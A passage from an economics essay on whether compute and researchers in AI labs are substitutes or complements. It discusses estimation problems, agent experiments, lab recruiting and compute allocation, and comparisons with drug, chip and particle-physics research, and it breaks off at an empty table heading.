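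Whitfill replied that such an error need not affect σ. If true research compute is q times the figure in the data, the constant absorbs ln q as long as q is unrelated to the relative price. But labs may have used more experiment compute per unit of training compute as chips became cheaper. If q rose by 0.7% for every 1% rise in the relative price, the estimates would become about 3.3 in the baseline and 0.6 in the near-frontier version. A history of each lab's ratio of experiment to training compute would show whether this happened, but outsiders have figures for only a few recent years.

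### Why better records would not be enough

Even with a perfect time series of a lab's staff, compute and input prices, we can't separate σ from technical change that favours one input unless we assume something about how that change happened. The economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez analysed this problem in 1978.

To see why, let B_K be the useful research work that a lab gets from a unit of compute, and B_H the useful work it gets from an employee. If both can change over time, the baseline regression becomes

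ln(K_research/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) · ln(B_K/B_H) + constant

We can observe compute, headcount and prices, but not B_K or B_H. Suppose B_K/B_H changes by δ% whenever the relative price rises by 1%. The slope in the data is then σ + (σ − 1)δ. A slope of 2.58 fits a σ of 2.58 if δ is 0, a σ of 1.5 if δ is about 2, and a σ of 0.6 if δ is about −5. The same data are consistent with compute and staff being either substitutes or complements, and a longer series with the same trends wouldn't distinguish between the two.

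The two versions of the model are based on different assumptions about this unobserved change. In the baseline, the usefulness of a unit of compute relative to an employee stays constant. In the near-frontier version, it falls in exact proportion to the growth of training runs. Choosing between them requires evidence about how research works.

Another solution is to use wage differences that are unrelated to the technology, as Oberfield and Raval did by comparing factories in different places. Whitfill and Wu similarly used wages for skilled workers in each lab's area as an instrument, a variable that should affect compute per employee only through the relative price. They argue that local wages are unlikely to change a global AI company's technology in the short run, and using the instrument barely changed their estimates.

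This check is weaker than it looks. Giving each lab its own constant removes the lasting wage gaps between cities, which leaves mainly changes over time. Most of the change in the relative price came from cheaper compute, which rising local wages didn't cause. The instrument probably predicts the relative price well only because both trend upward. Research technology also has trends, so the instrument doesn't isolate σ. In the near-frontier version, the instrument also predicts the relative price only weakly, with an F-statistic of 9.9 against a common minimum of 10.

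Research can also affect prices, a problem economists call simultaneity. If new methods make researchers more productive, labs may pay them more and give each of them more compute. Wages and compute per employee would then rise together, which would look like substitution in the regression.

The headcounts weight all employees equally, so a new salesperson counts as much as a leading researcher. If labs added sales and product staff faster than researchers as their businesses grew, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show. The model also doesn't account for faster or more capable researchers.

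The filled-in wages cause a different error because they assume that salary is always 40% of pay. If stock became a larger part of pay, this assumption understates wage growth and makes the baseline σ too high. For example, if the relative price really rose by 1.5% for every 1% in the data, a measured σ of 2.58 would fall to 1.7.

When the wage is calculated as staff costs divided by PitchBook's headcount, as it is for DeepMind, a headcount that is 10% too high makes both the wage and compute per employee about 9% too low. Because such errors change both variables by the same proportion, they pull the estimated slope towards 1.

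All of this assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its GPUs only 1.18-fold. That would make the labour elasticity about 2.5 times the compute elasticity, but the commenter estimated that spending on wages was only 0.28 times spending on research compute. Whitfill answered that the best available spending ratio was 0.7, from press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending, which is still less than a third of 2.5. Whitfill agreed that hiring delays and bulk discounts on chips would bias the estimate of σ, especially if they had changed over time, and suggested adding earlier headcounts to the regression to partly correct for this.

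### Efficiency gains that raise both inputs

Another commenter questioned whether σ matters as much as the paper implies, because more efficient software can increase the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers. When σ is below 1, the commenter's condition for acceleration is φ > 0, which is the earlier condition φ + λ · min(a, b) > 1 with λ, a and b all equal to 1.

A commenter in the thread doubted that efficiency would improve at the same rate for experiments and AI researchers, because experiments consist mostly of training while AI researchers run on inference. Whitfill then worked through a model with separate efficiencies for the two. If both kinds of efficiency improve fast enough to sustain their own acceleration, the loop accelerates whatever σ is. Complementarity matters only when one would accelerate and the other would not. Whitfill called this an update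 to the original view.

The objection also affects the estimate of σ. If better algorithms let a chip do more useful experiments, the effective price of compute fell faster than rental prices did. Whitfill assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months, lowered the price of compute accordingly, and got a baseline σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10 (last row of the results table). With this adjustment, the estimate no longer provides evidence of strong substitution.

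But the adjustment covers only the price. If efficiency A makes each unit of compute A times as useful, it also multiplies the quantity of useful compute, so the correct regression is

ln(A · K_research/H) = σ · ln(A · w/r) + constant

If efficiency and the relative price both followed steady trends, the drop in the coefficient from 2.58 to 0.89 implies that efficiency made up about 66% (1 − 0.89/2.58) of the growth in the adjusted relative price. Including A on the left-hand side adds 0.66 to the coefficient, which gives a σ of about 1.5. Compute and labour are then substitutes again, though less strongly than in the main estimate. The near-frontier version doesn't change, because A cancels out of the number of experiments.

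### Experiments and surveys that could measure σ

Later work treats the question as open. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the 2025 paper only for the possibility that experiments strongly complement research labour. Some forecasters assume an answer. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, and describes this assumption as plausible and as a way to simplify the model.

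A randomised trial would avoid the identification problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute. A team's budget would then not depend on how good it was or which methods it had.

Such a trial would need large differences in compute between teams. Suppose compute and labour start with equal elasticities and a team gets ten times as much compute with the same staff. Its research effort should rise 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, 3.2-fold if σ is 1, and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. If its compute only doubled, its effort should rise 1.33-fold, 1.41-fold or 1.46-fold, and ordinary variation between teams could easily hide the difference.

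Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of people. Agents are easy to copy, so every team could have identical workers. The trial would then measure σ between compute and that agent's labour, which could differ from the value for human labour if agents are worse at choosing experiments.

The easiest method proposed is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Multiplying the two separate gains gives less than the gain from doubling both if compute and labour are complements, and more if they are substitutes. Suppose doubling both would double progress and the two inputs matter equally. If a manager says that doubling either input alone would multiply progress by 1.33, the implied σ is 0.5. If the answer is 1.46, the implied σ is 2. Few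 people could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. Asking about tenfold changes would separate the answers more, but managers have less experience of changes that large.

Surveys about which resources researchers lack can't replace these questions. More than 500 AI researchers answered the survey in *Resource Democratization*, and they were more concerned about talent and data than about access to compute. Their answers suggest which input they most want more of, but not how well one input could substitute for another.

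Scaling studies could help researchers choose between the two versions of the model by testing many algorithmic changes at several model sizes and measuring how often results from small runs hold in large ones. If small runs remain good predictors as frontier models grow, experiments need not use more compute just because training runs do.

Some indirect evidence already suggests that results from small experiments don't extrapolate easily to larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that a few innovations that help more at larger scales may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Researchers interviewed by Forethought also described algorithms that work at large scales but not at small ones. This evidence supports the assumption behind the near-frontier version, but not its estimate of σ.

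In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trial, the version with AI labour and the survey of managers as data they would like. Two recent studies of AI agents come close to the kind of experiment they describe.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, had agents try to improve on a record of about 86 seconds in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). It compared their progress per dollar with that of human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but humans made more progress per dollar once budgets passed a threshold of at most about $3,000.

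Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If that mix were the cheapest, the agents' own labour would have an output elasticity of 0.1 to 0.3. But METR gave the agents constant access to four servers of H100 chips and thinks they ran experiments inefficiently as a result. The study also didn't vary the amount or price of compute between runs, so it can't show how agents would adapt to having less. Repeating it with randomly chosen limits on chips and on the agents' own inference would give a direct estimate of σ for this task.

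When agents decide how much compute to use, comparing their results isn't enough to isolate the effect of compute. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher even when the agent and model were the same, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. More compute may have caused the better scores, or agents whose search was going well may have kept going. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still completed 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute, so low compute use didn't mean that an agent had given up.

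## Compute per researcher as a recruiting offer

Recruiting offers also give some evidence of how labs value researchers and compute. In July 2025, while Meta was hiring for its new Superintelligence Labs, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised researchers there "the greatest compute per researcher", Converge Digest reported. Labs would have reason to make such offers even if σ were well above 1, so the offers don't show that compute and researchers are complements, with σ below 1.

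### What Meta offered

In the same post, which TweakTown quotes at more length, Zuckerberg said Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute and build the industry's most "talent-dense" team. In an interview with The Information that month, he said having the most compute per researcher was an advantage "not just for doing the work, but for attracting the best people" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Windows Central quotes him as saying that recruits used to ask how large their role would be, but AI researchers wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many GPUs as possible.

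Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that recruits would have "unparalleled compute" as Meta built several very large clusters, the first due in 2026. He also said he had become more convinced that small teams do the best frontier research, because each member needs to understand the whole system. By contrast, he said, hundreds or thousands of people can test separate improvements to Meta's advertising and recommendation systems.

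Meta raised pay at the same time. Zuckerberg called reports of nine-figure signing bonuses inaccurate, according to Outlook Business' *Zuckerberg Says Autonomy & Access to Compute Power, Not Pay*. But *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes total pay packages that large. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had written a year earlier that Meta was going from very few GPUs per researcher to a great many. Because Meta offered recruits more money and more chips together, their decisions to join don't show how much pay they would have given up for the chips.

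Some researchers left Meta despite its compute. Rishabh Agarwal resigned in August 2025, five months after joining, and wrote that the decision was hard "given the talent and compute density" of the new lab. He wanted "a different kind of risk", according to New India Abroad. The Decoder reports other early exits from Meta, including to OpenAI, but the reasons are not public.

### How OpenAI allocates compute

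Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the company's compute allocation in the Core Memory podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects and use the ranking to guide how they divide compute among a research staff of about 500. Chen said people get creative with "backroom deals" for GPUs. He also said that exploratory research uses more compute than training the final models, which is consistent with outside estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

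In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen described a more directed system. OpenAI gives large blocks of compute to between three and five main bets in each part of the research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools of compute to use on projects they believe in.

Researchers outside OpenAI's main projects seem to have found compute hard to get. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a *Financial Times* report that draws on ten current and former employees, describes researchers applying to executives for compute "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused, or received too little compute to validate their research.

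The clearest case of a researcher leaving over resources is Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning and left in January 2026. He wanted to study how models can keep learning from new data, and people close to him said OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more compute and staff. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach and thought the existing architecture was more promising. Chen rejected the wider claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research, saying that such research still received most of the company's compute.

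Tworek's case is weak evidence that compute was the binding input, because he also asked for staff and the dispute was partly about which research to pursue. The complaints about too little compute to validate an idea are more informative. If testing an idea takes a certain amount of compute, a researcher can't make up for a shortage by thinking longer. σ is therefore low within that project, although it can be higher for the whole lab.

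### Why the offers do not show that σ is below 1

Researchers plausibly value compute because it lets them achieve more, and labs offer it to strong researchers because they get more out of each chip. Each input would then raise the marginal product of the other. This is not enough to infer, as the argument for complements does, that σ is below 1 and that a shortage of either input would therefore cap research effort.

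With two inputs and constant returns to scale,

F_KL = F_K · F_L / (σ · F)

where F_KL is the change in a researcher's marginal product when the lab adds one unit of compute. It is also the change in a chip's marginal product when the lab adds one researcher. F, F_K and F_L are all positive, so F_KL is positive at any finite σ. It reaches zero only if compute and labour are perfect substitutes. Economists call inputs that raise each other's marginal product q-complements, which is a much weaker condition than having σ below 1.

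σ does affect how large the increase is. If compute rises by 1%, a researcher's marginal product rises by ε_K/σ percent. For a lab with a compute elasticity of 0.75, that is 1.5% if σ is 0.5 and about 0.4% if σ is 2. The table shows what happens when this lab doubles its compute and keeps the same staff, using the CES function.

| Effect of doubling compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort per researcher | +60% | +72% |
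| Marginal product of one more researcher | +156% | +31% |
| Marginal product of one more chip | −36% | −7% |

A recruit who cares about their own achievements would want the extra compute in both cases, and slightly more if the inputs were substitutes. The lab would also gain from hiring another researcher in both cases, but it would gain more if the inputs were complements. If the lab doubled its staff and kept the same compute, a chip's marginal product would also rise, by 31% at a σ of 0.5 and by 10% at a σ of 2.

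Giving the best researchers the most chips is no better evidence. Suppose one researcher does the work of five colleagues, and everyone runs separate projects. With constant returns, a chip's marginal product depends only on compute per unit of effective labour, so the lab should give that researcher five times as many chips as each colleague, whether σ is 0.5 or 2.

The cost of compute per researcher helps explain why labs compete so hard for such people. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $17 million on R&D compute for each of Chen's 500 researchers, compared with average staff pay of about $2.4 million including stock. A researcher who could get 10% more out of their share of the compute would be worth an extra $1.7 million a year. This calculation doesn't depend on σ, but it overstates the compute per person if many engineers outside the 500 also use it.

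### Requests for inference compute

Some candidates want compute to run AI agents rather than experiments. According to Slashdot, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that candidates increasingly ask how much "dedicated inference compute" they would have. TechSpot reports that candidates ask similar questions at other AI start-ups. Zero G Talent, a recruiting blog and so a weak source, describes a candidate at Microsoft who wanted a guaranteed daily minimum of tokens before agreeing to join.

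These requests don't even show that the compute raises the marginal product of human researchers. The formula above covers two inputs, and agents add a third. Suppose agents are perfect substitutes for people, σ between cognitive labour and experiments is 1, and the labour elasticity is 0.25. If the lab runs enough agents to double its cognitive labour without adding experiments, the marginal product of a human researcher falls by 41%. An individual researcher might still want a large allowance of agents, because whoever directs the agents is likely to get the credit for their work.

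### Other reasons to want or offer compute

Zuckerberg's comparison with earlier recruits suggests that GPUs have partly replaced how many people someone manages as a mark of status. OpenAI allocates compute according to how it ranks projects, so a large allocation there is also a sign that the leadership believes in a researcher's work. A former senior employee told the *Financial Times* that people outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens. More chips might have eased that feeling even if they did little for the research.

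Researchers may also want compute because it gives them autonomy. Someone with a guaranteed allocation can pursue an unpopular idea without asking an executive for credits each time. Zuckerberg said recruits liked the chance to start from a clean slate in a small team, according to Outlook Business, and Tworek said he was leaving to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. Another motive could be career prospects, since experience with very large training runs probably helps researchers get their next job. That gives them a reason to prefer large experiments even when smaller ones would teach the lab as much.

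A lab can also raise compute per researcher by employing fewer researchers. If the lab in the table kept its original compute and halved its staff, each remaining researcher would have twice as many chips, but total research effort would fall by 20% at a σ of 0.5 and by 14% at a σ of 2. Cutting the team would make sense only if it saved a lot of money or made the remaining people more productive. Zuckerberg's case for small teams is about productivity. A high ratio of chips to people may therefore reflect the difficulty of coordinating a large team, which the CES function leaves out.

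Part of Meta's offer was surely advertising. After the release of its Llama 4 models, which Kan and colleagues call disastrous, Meta had to persuade researchers that its next models would be better. Zuckerberg gave no figure for compute per researcher in his public statements, and the largest clusters he mentioned were not yet running. The promise also committed Meta to little, since it could use much of the same infrastructure elsewhere. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in July 2025 that the company was building with "fungibility in mind".

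Chen's account of Meta's recruiting suggests that compute was not decisive for many researchers. He said Meta approached half of his direct reports before it had hired anyone from OpenAI, and all of them declined. OpenAI did not match Meta's offers, and people stayed for pay several times lower. If Zuckerberg was right about compute, they also turned down more chips. Chen says they stayed because they believed in OpenAI's research and its financial prospects. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and unvested stock may have kept some of them there, but his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers simply choose the lab that offers them the most compute.

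### What would be better evidence

If a researcher took a pay cut in return for more compute, the size of the cut would show how much they value the compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, 100 GPUs running all year cost a lab about $1.75 million. If a researcher accepted $500,000 less in pay to have them, the lab would recover 29% of that cost, and the research would have to justify the rest.

We would still learn little about σ from one such choice. Offering researchers a choice between pay and chips at several levels of compute would be more useful. If a researcher starts with a compute elasticity of 0.75 and gets ten times as many chips, the marginal product of another chip falls to 9% of its original level if σ is 0.5, but only to 83% if σ is 2. If researchers value chips for the work they make possible, the pay they would give up for another chip should fall by similar proportions. The test would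 be less reliable if they mainly wanted chips for status.

Such pay cuts would also change how to interpret a lab's budget. Suppose a lab spends 25 on staff and 75 on compute, and each extra $10 of compute per researcher lets it pay that researcher $1 less. A tenth of the compute bill, or 7.5, is then in effect a form of pay. Hiring another researcher costs more than the salary, because it leaves fewer chips for each colleague and the lab has to pay them more to compensate. Adding the 7.5 to the 25 spent on staff gives a labour elasticity of 0.325, although the staff share of spending is only 25%.

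Meta has openly traded staff against compute, but across the whole company. At a staff meeting on 30 April 2026, Zuckerberg explained planned layoffs by saying that compute infrastructure and people were Meta's two major cost centres, and that spending more on one left less for the other (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* reports that he attributed the layoffs to infrastructure spending, so they are not evidence that AI had taken over the work. Any company with a limited budget has to choose between staff and compute, whatever σ is. The layoffs also were not confined to a research lab, so they are weak evidence about the trade-off between researchers and experiments.

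An internal rule for exchanging research positions for GPUs would be much more informative, especially if the lab changed the rate. Suppose the lab raised the rate from 100 GPUs per position to 200. Teams that choose the most productive mix they can get would increase their compute per researcher 1.4-fold if σ is 0.5 and fourfold if σ is 2. To rule out other causes, the lab could change the rate for randomly chosen teams. Chen says OpenAI's compute reviews also consider whether people are working on the highest priorities, so the company already makes decisions about compute and staff together. He doesn't mention a fixed exchange rate between GPUs and positions.

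## Capital and labour in pharmaceutical, semiconductor and big-science research

Drug companies pay for clinical trials, chipmakers for fabrication equipment and physicists for particle accelerators. All three fields spent heavily on things other than staff long before AI labs did, so they offer a way to check whether a low share of spending on staff means people no longer limit research.

### The US survey of business R&D

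The main figures on how companies divide their research spending come from an annual survey by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. It covers for-profit companies outside farming with at least ten US employees and at least $50,000 of R&D. For 2023, the latest year available, NCSES sampled 46,000 companies and 71% responded. The survey counts product development as R&D but excludes routine testing and software work that needs no technical advance.

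In 2023, US companies spent $635.5 billion of their own money on R&D they carried out themselves in the US, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. Pay and benefits cost $338.9 billion, stock compensation $83.3 billion and temporary staff $27.9 billion, which together make up 71% of the total. This is close to the labour share of roughly 70% on which a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its elasticity of 0.7 for cognitive labour. Facilities and equipment, including rent, depreciation and purchases expensed immediately, made up only 7%. Another 12% was classed as other costs.

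The labour share was 69% in 2022, and the whole rise came from stock. Other pay stayed at 58% of costs.

NCSES counts the equipment a company buys for research only as it depreciates, so its figures could hide a surge in investment. In 2023, companies bought $38.0 billion of assets for R&D and recorded $26.6 billion of depreciation. Counting the purchases instead of the depreciation would lower labour's share of all the R&D they performed only slightly, from 70% to 69%.

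Industries differ much more. Figures in NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company* imply that labour made up 61% of R&D costs for manufacturers and 80% for other companies in 2022. Stock-based compensation accounts for more than half of that gap, at 6% of R&D costs in manufacturing and 18% elsewhere. Manufacturers also spent more on materials.

AI labs are far from the average on both measures. NCSES's *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign R&D paid for by the company and others* puts the cost of US business R&D at $339,400 per R&D employee in 2023. OpenAI spent at least $4.8 million on R&D per employee in 2025, even counting staff who did no research. NCSES estimates that companies spent about $62 billion on AI research in 2023, but it does not break this down by type of cost.

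### Drug trials and the people who run them

Japan's Office of Pharmaceutical Industry Research (医薬産業政策研究所) surveyed what each stage of drug development costs, how long it takes and how often it succeeds. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients. The table's last two columns are calculated from the survey's figures, assuming the costs are averages for one project.

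| Stage | Cost per project (¥m) | Months | Success rate | Projects started per approved drug | Cost per approved drug (¥bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 327 | 48.0 | 51.0% | 29.6 | 9.7 |
| Preclinical | 632 | 23.0 | 91.7% | 15.1 | 9.5 |
| Phase I | 1,132 | 23.5 | 55.3% | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| Phase II | 2,578 | 31.5 | 26.2% | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| Phase III | 8,083 | 37.0 | 52.2% | 2.0 | 16.2 |
| Filing | 320 | 9.0 | 95.5% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
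| Total | 13,072 | 172 | 3.4% | | 71 |

For a drug that succeeds at every stage, clinical trials make up 90% of the cost. Including failed projects lowers that share to about 73% and raises the share for discovery and preclinical work from 7% to 27%, because companies abandon many projects before the expensive Phase III trials.

Trials also involve a lot of labour. Doctors and nurses treat the patients, and other staff recruit them, check records and analyse results. Many drug companies hire contract research firms to organise this work, so the drug companies' accounts show payments for services instead of wages.

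Biotechnology research firms with one to nine employees spent 33% of their R&D budgets on their own staff in 2023 and 40% on R&D by others, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*. Computer systems design firms of the same size spent 76% on their own staff and 5% on R&D by others, according to NCSES figures.

We can estimate the hidden labour from the costs of companies that do research for others. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* shows that larger biotechnology research companies spent 46% of the cost of such work on pay, stock and temporary staff. If the small firms' contractors divided their costs the same way, 18 points of the 40% spent on contractors went to labour, and the total labour share was 52% instead of 33%. This estimate is probably still too low, because another 17% of the contractors' costs went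 to services from other companies, which also include labour.

For US business R&D as a whole, correcting for purchased research makes little difference. Companies paid others $45.3 billion for research in 2023. Adding that amount to total costs, but none of it to labour costs, gives a labour share of 66%. The share is 70% if labour made up 61% of the purchased research, which is the average for all R&D that companies do for outside payers. The correction matters most in manufacturing, which includes drugmakers. According to NCSES's *Domestic R&D performance, by source of funds, performer, industry, and company size*, manufacturers bought $39.5 billion of the $45.5 billion of R&D that companies paid others to do in 2022.

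Time also appears to limit drug research. Trials and filing take 101 of the 172 months, so a drug would still need more than eight years even if unlimited scientific labour made discovery and preclinical work instantaneous. This delay doesn't cap the number of new drugs per year, because companies can run many trials at once if they have enough patients, trial staff and money. But it slows research in which each trial depends on the results of the one before.

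*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models this serial constraint by assuming that the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. If 1% more effort raises the rate of progress by 0.75% today, ten million times more effort makes progress only 13 times faster, because the elasticity of progress with respect to total research effort falls from 0.75 to about 0.06. With a constant elasticity of 0.75, progress would be almost 180,000 times faster. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Once that is included, the paper accepts that a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly achievable under the logarithmic model.

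Discovery scientists are important even though discovery receives a small share of spending. Only about a quarter of drugs succeed in Phase II. If better biology doubled that rate, companies would need half as many projects at every stage up to and including Phase II, and the cost per approved drug would fall by 38%, to ¥44 billion, mostly because companies would run fewer trials. Good scientists can thus substitute for trials, although hiring more of them would not necessarily raise the success rate.

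### Chip design and process research

Semiconductor companies spent 25.8% of their US sales on R&D in 2023, compared with 17.8% in pharmaceuticals and 5.1% across all industries, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. The semiconductor figure covers both chip design and process research. Chip design requires engineers, design software, computers for simulation and a few batches of test chips. Process research, which develops ways to manufacture smaller or better transistors, requires fabrication equipment. One extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip, costs well over $100 million.

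An industry's staff share can therefore change even if no team works differently. Suppose a company's design teams spend 80% of their budget on staff, its process teams spend 40%, and the two budgets are equal. The company's staff share is 60%. If it gives up manufacturing and closes the process teams, the share rises to 80%.

Process research is also hard to cost, because the same machines can make chips for sale. For example, a company might depreciate a $200 million machine over five years and use it for research a quarter of the time, which adds $10 million a year to the research budget. With 100 engineers at $300,000 each, the staff share is 75%. But if that machine time could have earned $30 million a year from production, valuing it at that amount lowers the staff share to 50%.

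A chip designer can test most ideas in simulation, so progress depends heavily on engineers' time and on how well the simulation predicts the real chip. A process researcher, by contrast, usually has to wait weeks or months for a silicon wafer to pass through hundreds of manufacturing steps. Extra engineers can plan better tests or fit more variations onto one wafer, but they can't shorten the wait much. They may also be hard to find, since few people have experience with the newest equipment.

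The best-known measure of research effort in the semiconductor industry comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They calculated effort by dividing R&D spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money spent on a lithography machine is counted as if it had paid for researchers. Their result shows that progress became more expensive, but not whether the extra money went to people or equipment.

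### Machine time at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year, roughly half of it on personnel and the rest on materials, energy and other costs. It spends a larger share of its budget on staff than most AI labs do, even though it runs the world's largest particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider.

CERN's budget excludes the pay of most of the physicists who work on its experiments. CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff members, but more than 10,000 visiting researchers use its facilities, and universities and other institutes pay most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that CERN spends 600 million francs on personnel and 600 million on everything else. If 10,000 visitors spend half their time on CERN research and each costs 100,000 francs a year, they add 500 million francs of labour, which raises labour's share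 of the total from 50% to about 65%. But the same institutes also paid for much of the detectors, and counting that spending would lower the share.

Machine time limits some of this research. The Large Hadron Collider was shut down for upgrades from early 2013 to 2015 and again from the end of 2018 to 2022. Physicists could not collect new collision data during the shutdowns, but they kept publishing results from the data they already had, so their own time also limited the research.

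How well labour can replace machine time depends on the question. In many measurements, random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of collisions, so an analysis that makes the result 20% more precise has the same effect as collecting 1.44 times as much data. Physicists can also improve the filters that select which collisions to keep, since the detectors record only a tiny fraction of them. But no amount of analysis can reveal a particle that is too heavy for the collider to produce. σ could therefore be fairly high for precise measurements of known particles and close to zero for a search that needs a more powerful machine.

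### What carries over to AI labs

Direct estimates of σ would make these comparisons much more useful, but most estimates are for production, like Oberfield and Raval's for factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* states that capital complements labour in research but does not estimate σ. Spending shares can't replace such estimates, because if wages and equipment prices rise at the same rate and technology stays the same, the staff share stays constant whatever σ is. A steady labour share in drug research would therefore be weak evidence about how easily trials and scientists can replace each other.

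AI labs resemble each field in some ways. Like drug companies, they start with small tests that don't always predict full-scale results. Almost half of the drugs that pass Phase II fail Phase III. Labs also buy some labour indirectly, for example by paying another company for training data that people wrote. Like chipmakers, they own or rent equipment that could otherwise earn money from customers. Their researchers, like physicists at CERN, compete for time on shared machines.

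The table compares the main expensive input in each field.

| | Drug trials | Chip process research | CERN | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one test | Two to three years per phase | Weeks to months | Up to years for rare events | Days for a small trial, about three months for a large run |
| Can the organisation quickly buy more? | Sometimes, if patients and trial staff are available | Rarely | No | Often, at a higher price |
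| Does the price per unit fall quickly? | No | No | No | Yes, over the past decade |
| Can the input do research itself? | No | No | No | Partly, by running AI agents |

Because its tests are shorter, AI research is less like drug development than the spending shares suggest. An AI lab can learn from a small experiment and start another in the same week, so having to wait for one result before starting the next test delays it much less than a drug company. This advantage shrinks if only experiments near the scale of the newest models are informative.

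Falling compute prices could make AI labs' budgets more informative about σ, because a large change in relative prices should change staff's share of spending unless σ is 1. They also make the budgets harder to interpret, because experiments may have had to grow along with the models. Drug companies face a milder version of this problem when regulators ask for larger trials. Compute prices also have not fallen steadily, as Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in 2026 showed.

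The last row of the table matters most. Suppose a drug company and an AI lab each spend 25 on staff and 75 on trials or experiments, and σ is 0.5 for both. If the drug company gets ten times as much trial capacity with the same staff, its research effort rises 3.1-fold, and its scientists become the main limit. The AI lab could use some of its extra chips to run agents. If agents could do all the work its staff do, and a dollar of compute bought as much of that work as a dollar of wages, the lab could expand cognitive labour and experiments together. Ten times as many chips would then raise its research effort 7.75-fold.

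Today's agents can't do all of that work, so a real lab would gain less. But even if agents can do only part of it, AI labs differ from the other three fields. A hospital that runs trials can't choose the next drug to test, and a collider can't analyse its own data, so an organisation that keeps adding either will eventually run short of scientists. An AI lab can make up part of that shortage with the same chips it uses for experiments.

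## What a falling staff share would reveal about automation

The staff share of a lab's spending is an unreliable measure of automation because it can fall even if people still do all the same work, or stay level while agents take over most of it.

### Moving tasks and adding compute

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, define automation as technology that lets machines do tasks people used to do. A lab's tasks include proposing a change to a model, writing the code, launching a trial and judging the result. The lab automates one of these tasks if an agent takes over the judging. If a researcher gets ten times as many chips but still plans and judges every experiment, the lab has increased compute per person without automating those tasks.

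In their model, labour's share of costs is

s = 1 / (1 + [(1 − Γ)/Γ] · p^(1−σ))

Γ is roughly the share of tasks that people do, and p is the price of machine work relative to the same amount of human work. The parameter σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. Cheaper compute lowers p, while automation lowers Γ, which is a fixed weight in the simpler CES function.

Suppose people do half of the tasks and machine work costs about as much as human work, so p is 1 and labour's share is 50%. If machines then take over half of the tasks people do, labour's share falls to 25%, whatever σ is.

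Acemoglu and Restrepo use this model to look for automation in US industries. They estimate how much of the change in an industry's labour share comes from relative prices, and attribute the rest to changes in who does which tasks. Doing the same for an AI lab would require a value for σ, which lab data have not established. Suppose a lab's staff share falls from 30% to 20% while machine work becomes half as expensive relative to human work. If σ is 0.5, the price change alone would have raised the share to 38%, so machines must have taken over many tasks. If σ is 2, it would have lowered the share to 18%, so tasks must have moved slightly towards people.

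Automation can also lower the staff share without speeding up research much. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that a machine only slightly better than the workers it replaces displaces a lot of labour but raises productivity only a little. Suppose a lab spends $25 million on staff and $75 million on compute, and agents take over work that cost $10 million in wages, using $9.5 million of inference. The staff share falls from 25% to about 15%, but the lab saves only 0.5% of its budget.

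New tasks for people push the staff share back up, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. At an AI lab, the new tasks might include checking agents' results and deciding which systems the agents may use.

### Seven causes of a falling share

The table shows what we would expect if each cause acted alone. "Stock pay" means the expense recorded in the accounts, which can change with the company's valuation even if the work stays the same.

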